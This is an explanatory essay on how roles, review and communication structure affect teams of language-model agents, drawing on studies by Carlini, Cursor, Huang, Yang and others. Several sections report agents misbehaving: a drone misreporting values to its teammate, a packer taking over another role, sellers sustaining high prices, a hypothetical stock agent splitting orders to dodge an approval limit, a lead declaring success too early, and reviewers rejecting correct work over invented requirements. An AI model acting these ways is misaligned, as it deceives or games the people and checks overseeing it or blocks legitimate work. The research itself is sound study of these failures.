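In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler without a lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software Git made the second agent choose another. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to fix.

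Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs.

Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, including one that merged duplicate code, so claiming tasks evidently hadn't prevented all duplication. But dividing the kernel, rather than assigning these jobs, got the agents working in parallel again. Naming an owner for each step is useful only once the work has been divided into separate steps.

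### How Cursor added and removed roles

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several team designs while its agents built a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* summarizes them, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives more detail.

| Version | Roles | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | None | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and avoided hard tasks |
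| Pipeline | Planner, executor, workers, judge | The team waited for its slowest worker and couldn't revise the plan until the next round |
| Single lead | An executor that also planned, and workers | The lead stopped at random, did the work itself and declared success too early |
| Tree | Planners that could appoint sub-planners, and workers | Some agents still edited the same files, which Cursor tolerated |

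The agents with equal status coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. They held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without locking it. Carlini's agents coordinated better, perhaps because each task had its own file and Git resolved competing claims to the same task.

Lin says adding roles solved most of the coordination problems, but the pipeline proved too rigid. The single lead then had too many jobs. In the final design, planners write no code and workers don't talk to one another. A worker can still report a bad plan, because its final message to the planner includes concerns, findings and departures from the instructions. The executor in the invoicing example had no field for reporting these.

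Cursor also dropped an "integrator" role that was supposed to check quality and merge everyone's changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for that one agent, and Lin removed it after finding that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. A rule that every change must be free of errors caused similar delays, and agents abandoned their own tasks to try to fix the same small mistake. Lin concluded that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

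Dividing agents into planners and workers did not stop Cursor's agents from clashing. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares Cursor's old system with a redesigned one on rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual. Running on Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents' changes to a file collide, before Cursor paused it at about two hours. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Planners in the old system also duplicated one another's designs, leaving three separate SQL packages in the code.

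Both systems had the same two roles, so the roles alone didn't prevent conflict. Cursor made ownership of decisions stricter by telling planners never to let the same question be decided in two branches of the project. A neutral agent now resolved conflicts between changes but, unlike the integrator, stepped in only when they occurred. Cursor also loosened control over edits by letting agents change code outside their own tasks if they left an explanation.

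Conflicts fell less sharply per change than in total. Agents in the old run saved about 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new run's pace, with roughly one conflict per change. If the new pace held for four hours, its agents saved around 1,900 changes, with at most about one conflict for every two. Much of the improvement therefore came from making fewer changes, and many of the old run's changes had probably been busywork. Cursor also altered many things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

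### Deadlock and work nobody wants

Huang and colleagues produced a deadlock by asking three agents to plan a festival under clashing cultural rules. One demanded silence at midday, when another wanted a large performance. A summary agent scored their progress from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 counted as agreement. Only one of three runs reached 8 within ten rounds. When the summary agent also suggested compromises, all three runs reached 8, usually within a few rounds.

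The mediator could not impose a solution, so this supports a role that makes proposals but offers little evidence about final authority. Even that support is weak, because the agent that suggested the compromises also scored them.

Teams can also stall because each agent waits for another to take an unattractive task. In another scenario, three agents chose among three steps of a project, and the project failed unless each step had a different owner after five rounds. When agents were given only a vague instruction to consider the system's interest, 3 of 6 runs failed. When they were warned that the project would fail if any step was unassigned, 1 of 6 failed. But when one or two steps offered little reward for the time they took, 5 of 6 runs failed despite the warning.

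One of the better arguments for fixed roles is that if a designer or coordinator assigns every step, no step can go unclaimed, although its owner might still do it badly. Huang and colleagues didn't test assignment, but Cursor's experience is consistent with this argument. When its agents had equal status, they made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems until planners began assigning them.

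### Shared resources and rival goals

Assigning jobs doesn't settle how much of a shared resource each job may use. In a further scenario, five agents with distinct jobs, such as making images or writing code, shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each asked for between 2 and 8 units. If the total *R* exceeded 20, software cut every request:

units received = units requested × (20 / *R*)²

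If every agent asks for 4 units, each gets 4. If one of them asks for 8 instead, *R* is 24, and that agent gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 while the others get about 2.8. If they all ask for 8, each gets only 2. Any one agent gains by asking for more, but they all lose if everyone does it.

Prompts that put the system's needs first reduced the excess demand but never eliminated it. A quota of 4 units each would necessarily eliminate it. This is consistent with Heng's TeamBench result, in which teams exceeded a shared limit on commands until software enforced it.

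However, less conflict doesn't always mean more finished work. Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, share a processor with 20 cheap hours. Each agent's job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could promote another agent to the front of the queue. When promotion was free, A and C tended to promote each other, using up all the cheap hours and leaving B with nothing finished. An $80 fee weakened this alliance, which the researchers count as an improvement.

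But with the fee, only A finished its job, whereas both A and C had finished without it. Under strict queue order, no agent would have finished, because the three long stages would have taken 18 hours. That would have left too little cheap time for any short stage, and no agent could have afforded the later price. Excluding B was unfair, but the alliance got the most work done.

Agents with different goals may also abandon or abuse their roles. In a simulated warehouse, a fast "packer" earned points for each operation and lost points while waiting for a slower "picker". The packer took over some of the picking in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with GPT-4o-mini. Software permissions could have stopped this, but it is unclear whether the warehouse shipped less when the packer switched jobs, because the researchers recorded only whether it switched.

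In a scenario with two exploring drones, one drone's role gave it the opportunity to mislead the other. It saw the whole map and reported each target's value to the second drone, which had no way to check. Both were instructed to put the team's score first and their own second, but the informed drone misreported values in all eight runs, 56 percent of them on average. Letting the second drone see the map would remove this problem, which strict role separation would preserve.

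### When roles cause the conflict

Role theory, which studies how expected duties shape behaviour in groups, gives a more general objection. Research on human organisations distinguishes role conflict, in which people face incompatible demands, from role ambiguity, in which they don't know what others expect of them. If either carries over to agents, assigning roles could itself create clashes.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), published by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical shop with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in inventory. When the stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent responds by marking everything "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the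 stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

Both agents are doing their assigned jobs, so stricter roles wouldn't help. The shop needs a shared target, or someone with the authority to choose between keeping the shelves full and keeping spare cash. Cursor saw a milder version of this conflict in practice, when planners with different understandings of the project kept reversing each other's changes to the same files.

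A defender of fixed roles could fairly reply that these roles are badly designed. But designing them well requires foreseeing how every pair of targets will interact, and part of the case against rigid roles is that designers may not be able to do that.

### Centralised teams and swarms

Reid and colleagues list six ways in which a team under one organisation's control can fail.

| Failure mode | What happens |
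|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on an earlier agent's error |
| Communication failures | A message loses information or changes meaning |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another knows, wants or will do |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense |

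The risks a team faces depend on its design. In a centralised team, one agent divides the task among specialists who generally can't see the whole task. If that agent divides the work badly, everyone's output suffers. In a swarm, agents discuss a shared goal with no one in charge, which makes them more prone to groupthink and to misunderstanding who knows what. Mixed motives are mainly a danger in a third design, where separate departments run their own long-lived agents.

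These are expert judgements, and the report's examples are invented. Still, the judgements suggest that centralising a team gives the specialists fewer chances to talk each other into a mistake, but also makes them less able to notice one made by the agent in charge. Reid and colleagues add that conformity is more likely when no agent has the job of criticising or verifying, which is a reason to have at least one fixed role.

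### Agreeing too readily

A critic is of little use if it defers to the agent it should be checking. Huang and colleagues tested for this deference in a system of five agents that selected a treatment for a patient. One agent recommended the treatment that medical guidelines supported. Another, playing a senior clinician, argued for a worse one. An auditor then checked the proposals, and a final agent made the choice.

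The team chose correctly in all ten runs. When the researchers told the auditor and the final agent that the clinician was highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong, the team chose the worse plan in all ten. The five roles and the medical facts had not changed, so describing one agent's status was enough to disable two safeguards. The experiment tested only one kind of task, but a change from zero to ten wrong choices in ten runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

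A majority can have a similar effect. In a debate about an overheating phone, analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineers who had read diagnostic logs correctly blamed a software bug. The moderator, who made the final choice, was wrong in 6 of 8 runs with seven analysts and three engineers, but in only 1 of 8 when the numbers were reversed. In all four runs where the moderator began with the right answer and faced an analyst majority, it changed its answer. The engineers' specialised role had given them the decisive evidence, but the moderator usually sided with the larger group.

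A companion test is less convincing. Ten agents assessed a false news story, and a summary agent wrongly declared it true in 6 of 10 runs. Huang and colleagues attribute the errors to the majority, but in 4 of those 6 runs the agents had judged the story false more often than true. The story's popularity may have swayed the summary agent, or the agent may have judged badly.

Taking on a role can also make an agent less likely to question its instructions. GPT-4o asked users to clarify ambiguous requests when it worked alone, but never did so as the first agent in a travel or trading team. When asked to plan a trip to "Springfield", for instance, it picked one of the many towns with that name, and the booking agents used that choice. The prompts for these roles didn't mention clarification, so an explicit instruction to ask might have prevented much of this.

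Agreement may also harm people outside the team. When three agents competed to sell identical goods, prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs with ordinary prompts, and in 3 of 5 runs with prompts that gave the sellers a patient personality focused on long-term rewards. None of the prompts mentioned fixing prices. Five runs of each kind are too few to show that the personality caused the difference.

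### Why role names don't make checkers independent

Designers often add several checkers in the hope that at least one will catch an error. Suppose there are three, and each misses an error 20 percent of the time. That is optimistic, given that TeamBench's verifiers approved about half of the failing work they judged. If the misses are independent, all three checkers miss the same error with probability

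0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose that in half of all cases the three share one outcome, so they either all catch the error or all miss it. In the other half they remain independent. The probability that all three miss it becomes

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4 percent, which is 13 times as high. More checkers would hardly help. Even a hundred would miss 10 percent of errors together, because the shared cases contribute that much however many checkers there are. Cutting the shared cases from half to a tenth, on the other hand, would bring the figure for three checkers down to 2.7 percent.

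Two of the Gradient Institute's failure modes, conformity and monoculture, could produce such shared outcomes, and they need different remedies. Conformity comes from agents reading one another's opinions, so a designer can reduce it by making the checkers decide separately. Monoculture comes from similarity between the models. Three copies of one model can miss the same error even if they never communicate, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Using models from different companies should help, but Reid and colleagues point out that those models often share training data and methods.

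Calling one copy of a model a "security reviewer" and another a "quality reviewer" changes only their instructions. This may lead them to look at different parts of the work, which would make their mistakes somewhat less alike. But both copies have the same training, so a designer can't assume the titles make them independent.

Varying what reviewers can read is more promising. Cursor tried giving reviewers a worker's full record, only its output or only the code, and also ran reviewers on different models. No single kind of reviewer caught everything. Lin reports that combining different kinds worked better and suspects that this did much to keep quality high, but gives no error rates.

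The same approach would suit the invoicing team. One checker could read the customer's complaint and the repaired program without seeing the plan. If the planner had wrongly blamed the date reader, that checker would at least not start from the planner's explanation.

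## How roles affect recovery from a wrong answer

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang and colleagues tested how roles affect a team's recovery from a wrong first answer. They compared a team with role instructions to a version without them, keeping the rest as similar as they could. The version without roles recovered more often, apparently in large part because it asked for outside feedback more often.

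### How the experiment worked

A planner, an executor and a reviewer, all played by the same model, take turns on a maths or science problem. A cycle is one round through the agents, and a run has at most six. If the reviewer approves the current answer, software submits it to an evaluator outside the team, a language model that can see the correct answer. The run ends if the answer passes. If it fails, the evaluator writes a hint that must not reveal the correct answer. If the reviewer doesn't approve the answer, the team starts the next cycle with no outside feedback.

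| Version | Instructions | Who sees the verdict and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Role-structured | A different prompt for each role | All three agents, for one cycle |
| Role-free | The same short prompt for all three | All three agents, for one cycle |
| Role-free, no feedback | The same short prompt for all three | Nobody |
| Enforced | The three roles, upheld by typed messages | All three agents, for one cycle |

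In the role-free versions, the third agent's approval still triggers submission. All four versions have the same turn order, evaluator and limit on model calls. The researchers tested all four on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths problems, with Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested all but the enforced version on SciBench, a set of college science problems, with Gemma and gpt-oss.

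First-pass accuracy is the share of runs in which the first answer the evaluator grades is correct. That answer may follow several cycles of discussion. If a team never submits, the evaluator grades its final answer once, and that grade counts as its first. Recovery covers only the runs that start with a wrong grade:

recovery = runs that end with a correct answer / runs whose first graded answer was wrong

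The role-structured Gemma team got its first graded answer wrong on 316 of 1,600 Omni-MATH problems. It ended with the right answer on 70 of those, a recovery rate of about 22 percent.

### What changed without roles

The role prompts did make agents specialise. Yang and colleagues counted the runs in which all three agents stated their own final answer in the first cycle, which suggests that each was solving the whole problem. On Omni-MATH, this happened in at most 12 percent of runs with roles and 88 to 97 percent without them. Most of the difference came from the planner, whose role prompt forbids it to answer. Some of it also reflects the role-free prompt, which asks every agent for its current answer.

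Specialisation didn't improve the first answer. With or without roles, first-pass accuracy on Omni-MATH was 80 percent for Gemma and about 31 percent for Llama. Gpt-oss scored 5 points higher without roles. This is unsurprising, since all three agents had the same abilities.

The difference between the teams arose after a wrong first answer. On Omni-MATH, the Gemma team without roles recovered from 61 percent of its wrong first answers, while the team with roles recovered from 22 percent. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, only the role-free team recovered on 89, and only the role-structured team on 4. Final accuracy was 92.1 percent without roles and 84.6 percent with them. The role-structured team did slightly worse than a single Gemma agent with the same limit on calls, which had scored 86.9 percent in an earlier set of runs.

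The role-free team recovered more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark. The evidence is weaker on SciBench, where repeating the Gemma experiment raised the *p*-value from 0.013 to 0.052. The table shows how often each team submitted in runs that began with a wrong answer.

| Model and benchmark | Submissions per run, with roles | Submissions per run, without roles | Role-structured runs that never submitted |
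|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 | 3.20 | 27% |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 | 3.53 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 2.71 | 74% |
| Gemma 4, SciBench | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3% |
| gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1% |

One rule in the reviewer's prompt accounts for part of the difference. In the cycle after a fail, the reviewer must send the work back, so a reviewer that obeys can submit at most three times in six cycles. But with Gemma on Omni-MATH, this rule covered only 19 percent of the reviewer's refusals. Another 53 percent came before the team had submitted anything, perhaps because a model told to criticise will usually find some fault.

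### One problem, cycle by cycle

Suppose the problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 of 6, but 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The example is invented, but the role-structured team's approvals and refusals roughly match Gemma's average in runs that began with a wrong answer.

| Cycle | With roles | Without roles |
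|---|---|---|
| 1 | The executor answers 41, counting the overlap twice. The reviewer asks for fuller working. | The team submits 41. The evaluator fails it and hints that some numbers count twice. |
| 2 | The executor adds working but keeps 41. The reviewer asks for another check. | The team subtracts the 4 multiples of 24 and submits 37. The evaluator hints that the overlap is larger. |
| 3 | The reviewer approves 41. The evaluator fails it and hints that some numbers count twice. | The team subtracts the 8 multiples of 12 and submits 33. It passes. |
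| 4 | The executor changes the answer to 37. The reviewer must send it back because of the rule. | |
| 5 | The reviewer may now approve, but asks for a clearer explanation. | |
| 6 | The reviewer asks for one more check, and the run ends. | |

The reviewer with a fixed role never approved 37, so the team never learned that 37 was wrong. The reviewer's requests for better working were reasonable, but none addressed the mistake. If it had approved 41 in the first cycle, the team would have received the same hint two cycles earlier.

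### Whether submissions explain the gap

Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the role prompts unchanged but submitting the answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. They ran this test once, with Gemma on 400 Omni-MATH problems. Recovery rose from 0.198 to 0.613, while first-pass accuracy barely changed. The role-free team's recovery on the same problems was 0.549, which is not detectably different from 0.613. At least for this model, the division of labour didn't prevent recovery once the reviewer could no longer block submissions.

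The researchers also compared the teams at equal numbers of verdicts by taking each problem that both teams first got wrong and cutting off the role-free run once it had received as many verdicts as the role-structured run. Across 998 such cases from all five settings, recovery was 0.009 higher with roles (95 percent interval −0.014 to +0.033).

About half the cases in this comparison don't measure recovery. In 507 of the 998, the role-structured team received only one verdict, so after the cut neither team had a chance to recover. In the other 491, the difference was +0.018, with an interval from −0.029 to +0.065. The result also depends on the scoring. In 20 of the 998 cases, the role-structured team ended the run with a correct answer it hadn't submitted. Counting unsubmitted answers raises the overall difference to +0.029, a small but statistically significant advantage for roles. The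 two teams may therefore use feedback about equally well, or the one with roles may use it slightly better.

The team without feedback submitted in almost every cycle but was never told that its answers had failed. With Gemma on Omni-MATH, it kept the same answer throughout 84.5 percent of its failed runs, and its recovery rate was only 5 percent, compared with 22 percent for the role-structured team. A researcher who accidentally removed the feedback along with the role prompts would have reached the opposite conclusion, that roles help recovery.

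### What typed enforcement did

In the enforced version, the reviewer can accept or criticise the executor's answer but has no field for its own. Reviewers approved more often under this format, though the study didn't establish why. The table compares the enforced and prompted teams on Omni-MATH.

| Model | Submissions per failed run | Recovery | Enforced runs that never finished | Change in final accuracy |
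|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 1.27 → 2.02 | 22% → 31% | 8.0% | −2.25 points |
| gpt-oss | 2.10 → 2.33 | 32% → 40% | 9.9% | −0.50 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 → 1.84 | 1% → 14% | 17.0% | +1.75 points |

Only Llama's gain in recovery is statistically significant. Final accuracy didn't improve overall because 8 to 17 percent of enforced runs ended early, after an agent used up its retries without producing a correctly formatted message. The researchers had decided in advance to count these runs as incorrect, which is reasonable because a team that can't finish hasn't solved the problem. If the unfinished runs were excluded, enforcement would appear to improve accuracy for all three models, by 1.9 to 4.5 points.

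Some of these losses came from the implementation. The researchers stopped an early trial because 74 percent of the rejected messages had hit the length limit, and they doubled the limit for the main experiment. Enforcement hides the shared history from the executor. Restoring that history raised Gemma's final accuracy by 4.5 points, mostly because more runs finished, but didn't help gpt-oss.

### Which results the researchers planned

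Yang and colleagues pre-registered five analyses, meaning they fixed them in writing before collecting the data. Most of the findings about feedback came from later analyses.

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does enforcement affect accuracy differently across models? | Pre-registered, main test | No significant difference |
| Does enforcement change final accuracy? | Pre-registered | A loss for Gemma, no clear change for the others |
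| Does enforcement stop planners from calculating? | Pre-registered | No, it only stops them from giving a final answer |
| Roles against no roles, both with feedback | Exploratory, but with a written plan before its data | More recovery without roles |
| Forced submission | Exploratory, one run | Recovery rises from 0.198 to 0.613 |
| Equal numbers of verdicts | Devised after seeing the data | Little difference |

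The main comparison and the forced-submission result are both exploratory. The forced-submission result is weaker evidence because it comes from a single run with one model, while the main comparison shows a large gap in the same direction in all five settings. The main planned test is also less conclusive than it appears, because the two comparisons involving Llama had too few problems to detect a plausible difference.

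### Whether the executor uses the reviewer's advice

In a cycle without submission, the team has only its own criticism to work with. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same lead researcher, examined what happens to that criticism. It compared a team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer with a team of three peers who discuss one shared answer and must all approve it. Both teams attempted 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, and all agents ran on gpt-oss-120b.

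| | Fixed roles | Peer discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Correct warnings after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correctly flagged answers that the team repaired | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers that survived a false warning | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The specialised reviewer's warnings were more reliable, but the executor usually kept its answer. In one run, the team had to find the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed a replacement, but the team still submitted 1. The replacement was very slightly too small, so submitting it would also have been wrong.

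Ignoring criticism also has a benefit, because some of it is wrong. The peers repaired more wrong answers but spoiled more right ones. The net gain from internal review was therefore similar, at 6.7 percentage points for the peers and 5.8 for the team with roles. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off when a model retries every answer that a detector flags:

change in correct answers = *N* × [*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*]

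Here *N* is the number of flagged answers, *π* is the share of them that are wrong, *R* is the share of those wrong answers that a retry corrects, and *D* is the share of flagged right answers that a retry makes wrong. In one test, the detector flagged 540 answers, of which about 88 percent were wrong. Retrying corrected 58 wrong answers but spoiled 50 right ones, for a net gain of 8.

Getting executors to use good criticism proved difficult. In the original setup tested by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, the executor changed its answer after 33.6 percent of correct warnings. When they required it to acknowledge the reviewer's point before answering, that rate fell to 17.5 percent. Placing the criticism directly in the executor's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3 percent, but the executor changed its answer after only 22.7 percent of correct warnings, so it is unclear whether better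 delivery of the criticism caused the improvement.

A team can act on criticism less often and still solve more problems. In a smaller test with Gemma 3, peers changed their answer after 74 percent of correct warnings, compared with 9 percent for the team with roles. Yet the team with roles solved 65.6 percent of the problems, while the peers solved 58.7 percent.

### Whether these results show that rigid roles are brittle

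With Gemma and Llama, Yang and colleagues' role-structured teams were brittle after a wrong answer. They matched the role-free teams on first answers but did much worse once a first answer had failed. However, the forced-submission run suggests that much of this gap came from the reviewer's decision right, which a designer can change without merging the roles.

The experiment also favoured frequent submission because the evaluator knew the answer, a wrong submission brought a hint and no penalty, and the run stopped at the first correct answer. Another attempt could hardly do harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts is correct as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance for each. If *p* is 0.2, making three attempts instead of one raises the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 49 percent. A team's attempts aren't really independent,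 but extra attempts still help.

Most real evaluators make mistakes. Suppose the invoicing team's test passes every correct repair and also 10 percent of wrong ones. On an easy bug, where 80 percent of attempted repairs are correct, the share of passing repairs that are wrong is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 2 percent

On a hard bug, where only 10 percent are correct, the share is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 percent

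*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that an answer which passes only after many attempts is more likely to be a false accept, because a long series of failures suggests that the problem is hard. If the test is imperfect, a team that keeps submitting until something passes will release more wrong work.

### When holding back pays

A reluctant reviewer is also a safeguard when submission cannot be undone, such as when the system e-mails corrected invoices to every customer. The value of this safeguard depends on how much harm a wrong release would do compared with a delay.

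The following numbers are invented. Suppose the executor produces 100 repairs, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer blocks 15 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 16 of the 80 correct ones. A person then sorts out each blocked repair at a cost of $10. If *C* is the cost of releasing a wrong repair, the expected costs are

without the reviewer: 20*C*

with the reviewer: 5*C* + 31 × $10

| Cost of each wrong release | Total without the reviewer | Total with the reviewer |
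|---|---|---|
| $2 | $40 | $320 |
| $21 | $420 | $415 |
| $200 | $4,000 | $1,310 |

The reviewer breaks even when 15*C* = $310, or when each wrong release costs about $21. It wastes money if a wrong release only means rerunning a test, but easily pays for itself if the release sends wrong dates to hundreds of customers. Yang and colleagues' maths experiment is closer to the first case, because a wrong submission there was useful.

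The tipping point also depends on how often the reviewer blocks good work. If it blocked 40 of the correct repairs instead of 16, the tipping point would be about $37. Such overcaution is common in some fields. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), language models reviewing computer-chip designs rejected correct modules 325 times, sometimes because they had invented requirements, and missed bugs 59 times. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the same overcaution in reviews of ordinary code.

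*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, finds that they lean towards accepting more often than towards rejecting, and TeamBench's verifiers approved about half of the failing work they judged. A designer therefore can't assume that a reviewer will reject work when in doubt, and would need to measure how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects work on the specific task.

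Mistakes do more harm in some actions than in others, so one fixed level of caution will rarely suit a whole task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. It can reasonably use the address to send printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They prove that, as a mistake becomes more harmful, the best choice can move from acting to checking and then to declining. If the check is unreliable and a mistake would be harmful enough, even a positive result doesn't justify acting. Their software allowed no harmful actions in its main test, but it let only 44 percent of proposed actions go ahead.

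A team can also get feedback without taking the risky action. The invoicing team could let any agent test the repair on copies of old invoices any number of times, but let only the verifier release it to customers. The agents would learn from their mistakes as freely as the role-free maths team did, and the restriction would apply only to the irreversible step.

Simple software checks can add feedback with little overhead. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects computer commands before they run. It caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands but also flagged 10 percent of valid ones. An agent can recover from a mistaken refusal by trying again, but not from a silent failure. However, the program checks only whether a command is valid, so it would not catch a valid command that emails the wrong invoices.

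*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate for agents that change bookings or phone settings. When the gate blocks an action, the agent sees which rule the action seems to break and can revise it. On telecom tasks, all eight models tested solved more problems with the gate and its related checks, but results on airline bookings were mixed. After two refusals, the gate lets the next attempt through unchecked so that it can't block the agent forever. That may be acceptable for a phone setting that the agent can change back, but a third attempt at e-mailing the invoices should go to a person.

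## How errors and lost messages spread through different structures

When a team doesn't correct a mistake, other agents read it and build on it. How far the mistake spreads depends on who reads whose messages. The links between agents also carry corrections and sound evidence, so a designer who removes links to contain mistakes may leave the team unable to recover when a message is lost.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

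*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim spreading through a team much as an infection spreads through a population. In the invoicing team, the claim might be that the bug is in the date reader. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or relies on it, but not if the output mentions it only to reject it.

Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim. After each round of messages, this probability becomes

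(1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − *βs*ⱼ)]

The correction rate *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The transmission rate *β* is the chance that an agent picks up the claim by reading one message from an agent that holds it. The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. It gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on, so 1 minus the product is the chance that at least one does.

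While few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies its prevalence by about

1 − *δ* + *βλ*

*λ* is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. *λ* measures how fast copies of the claim would multiply if every message passed it on and nobody corrected it. The claim spreads when the multiplier is above 1, or equivalently when *βλ* is greater than *δ*.

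Suppose four agents have a transmission rate of 0.2 and a correction rate of 0.4. These rates are invented.

| Structure | *λ* | *βλ* | Multiplier per round | Early on, the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 3 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Spreads |
| Star with two-way links | 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.95 | Dies out |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Dies out |

In the mesh, every agent reads three others, so *λ* is 3. In the star, the coordinator can pass a claim to three workers, and each can send it back. The number of paths the claim can take therefore triples every two rounds, so *λ* is √3 ≈ 1.73 per round. In the chain, the claim can't return to an agent that has already passed it on, so *λ* is 0.

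A claim can spread without taking over the team. With these rates, the full formula for the mesh settles at about a 29 percent chance that any given agent holds the claim, because agents keep correcting it. A star isn't always safe either. With six agents, its *λ* is √5 ≈ 2.24 and *βλ* is about 0.45, so the claim would spread there too.

### Why a chain can still be fragile

A *λ* of 0 means a claim can't circulate. But the last agent in a chain usually writes the team's answer, so a mistake by the first agent has to pass down the chain only once to reach that answer. If each handoff passes the mistake on 90 percent of the time, it gets through three handoffs about 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

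Xie and colleagues saw this when they tested the model. They gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each structure. The one-way chain reached 92 percent coverage, even though its *λ* is 0. The best-fitting transmission rate was 0.92, and the correction rate was almost zero.

A chain also offers few chances to correct a mistake. Early agents never learn what later agents found, and later agents have no second account to compare with the one they received. If a message is lost, the agents after it either stop or continue without the information. The model doesn't account for this loss, because it tracks the false claims that agents receive and has no term for true claims that fail to arrive.

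The codeword test is a weak basis for predicting real errors. Agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, which probably explains why the fitted correction rates were between 0 and 0.025. The fitted transmission rate ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, so a rate measured in one structure may not apply in another. For each structure, the researchers fitted two parameters to only four data points. They call the spreading condition a heuristic, and it is most useful for spotting loops in which agents might keep repeating one another's mistakes.

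### One unreliable agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on real tasks, with one unreliable agent in each of six existing systems. The test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers made agents unreliable in two ways. In one, they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would introduce subtle errors into its work. In the other, they left the agent unchanged but altered its messages, corrupting a fifth of the lines in each message by default.

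| Structure | Systems | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT, and a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester (Self-collaboration) | 23.7% |
| Flat | CAMEL, and one model playing several personas (SPP) | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Two debaters and a judge (MAD), and a team of four that recruits its members for each task (AgentVerse) | 5.5% |

The ranking was the same with both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the hierarchical advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical systems instead of 5.5. Each group has only two systems, which differ in size and prompts. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only on programming, where faults did the most damage (22.6 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for translation). This may have made the linear and flat groups look worse.

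Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical structure's advantage to an upper agent that sees several versions of the same work. In MAD, if one debater is faulty, the judge still hears from the other, whereas the tester in a linear team gets only the faulty coder's program. The benefit therefore seems to come from having two agents do the same job, which a strict division of labour normally avoids.

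The agent at the top can also be a weak point. MetaGPT solved 26.8 percent of the programming problems with a faulty engineer, but 22.0 percent with a faulty product manager. CAMEL also did worse when the faulty agent was giving instructions than when it was following them. These differences are only seven or eight problems out of 164, but they make sense, since an agent that simply follows instructions is unlikely to question a bad one.

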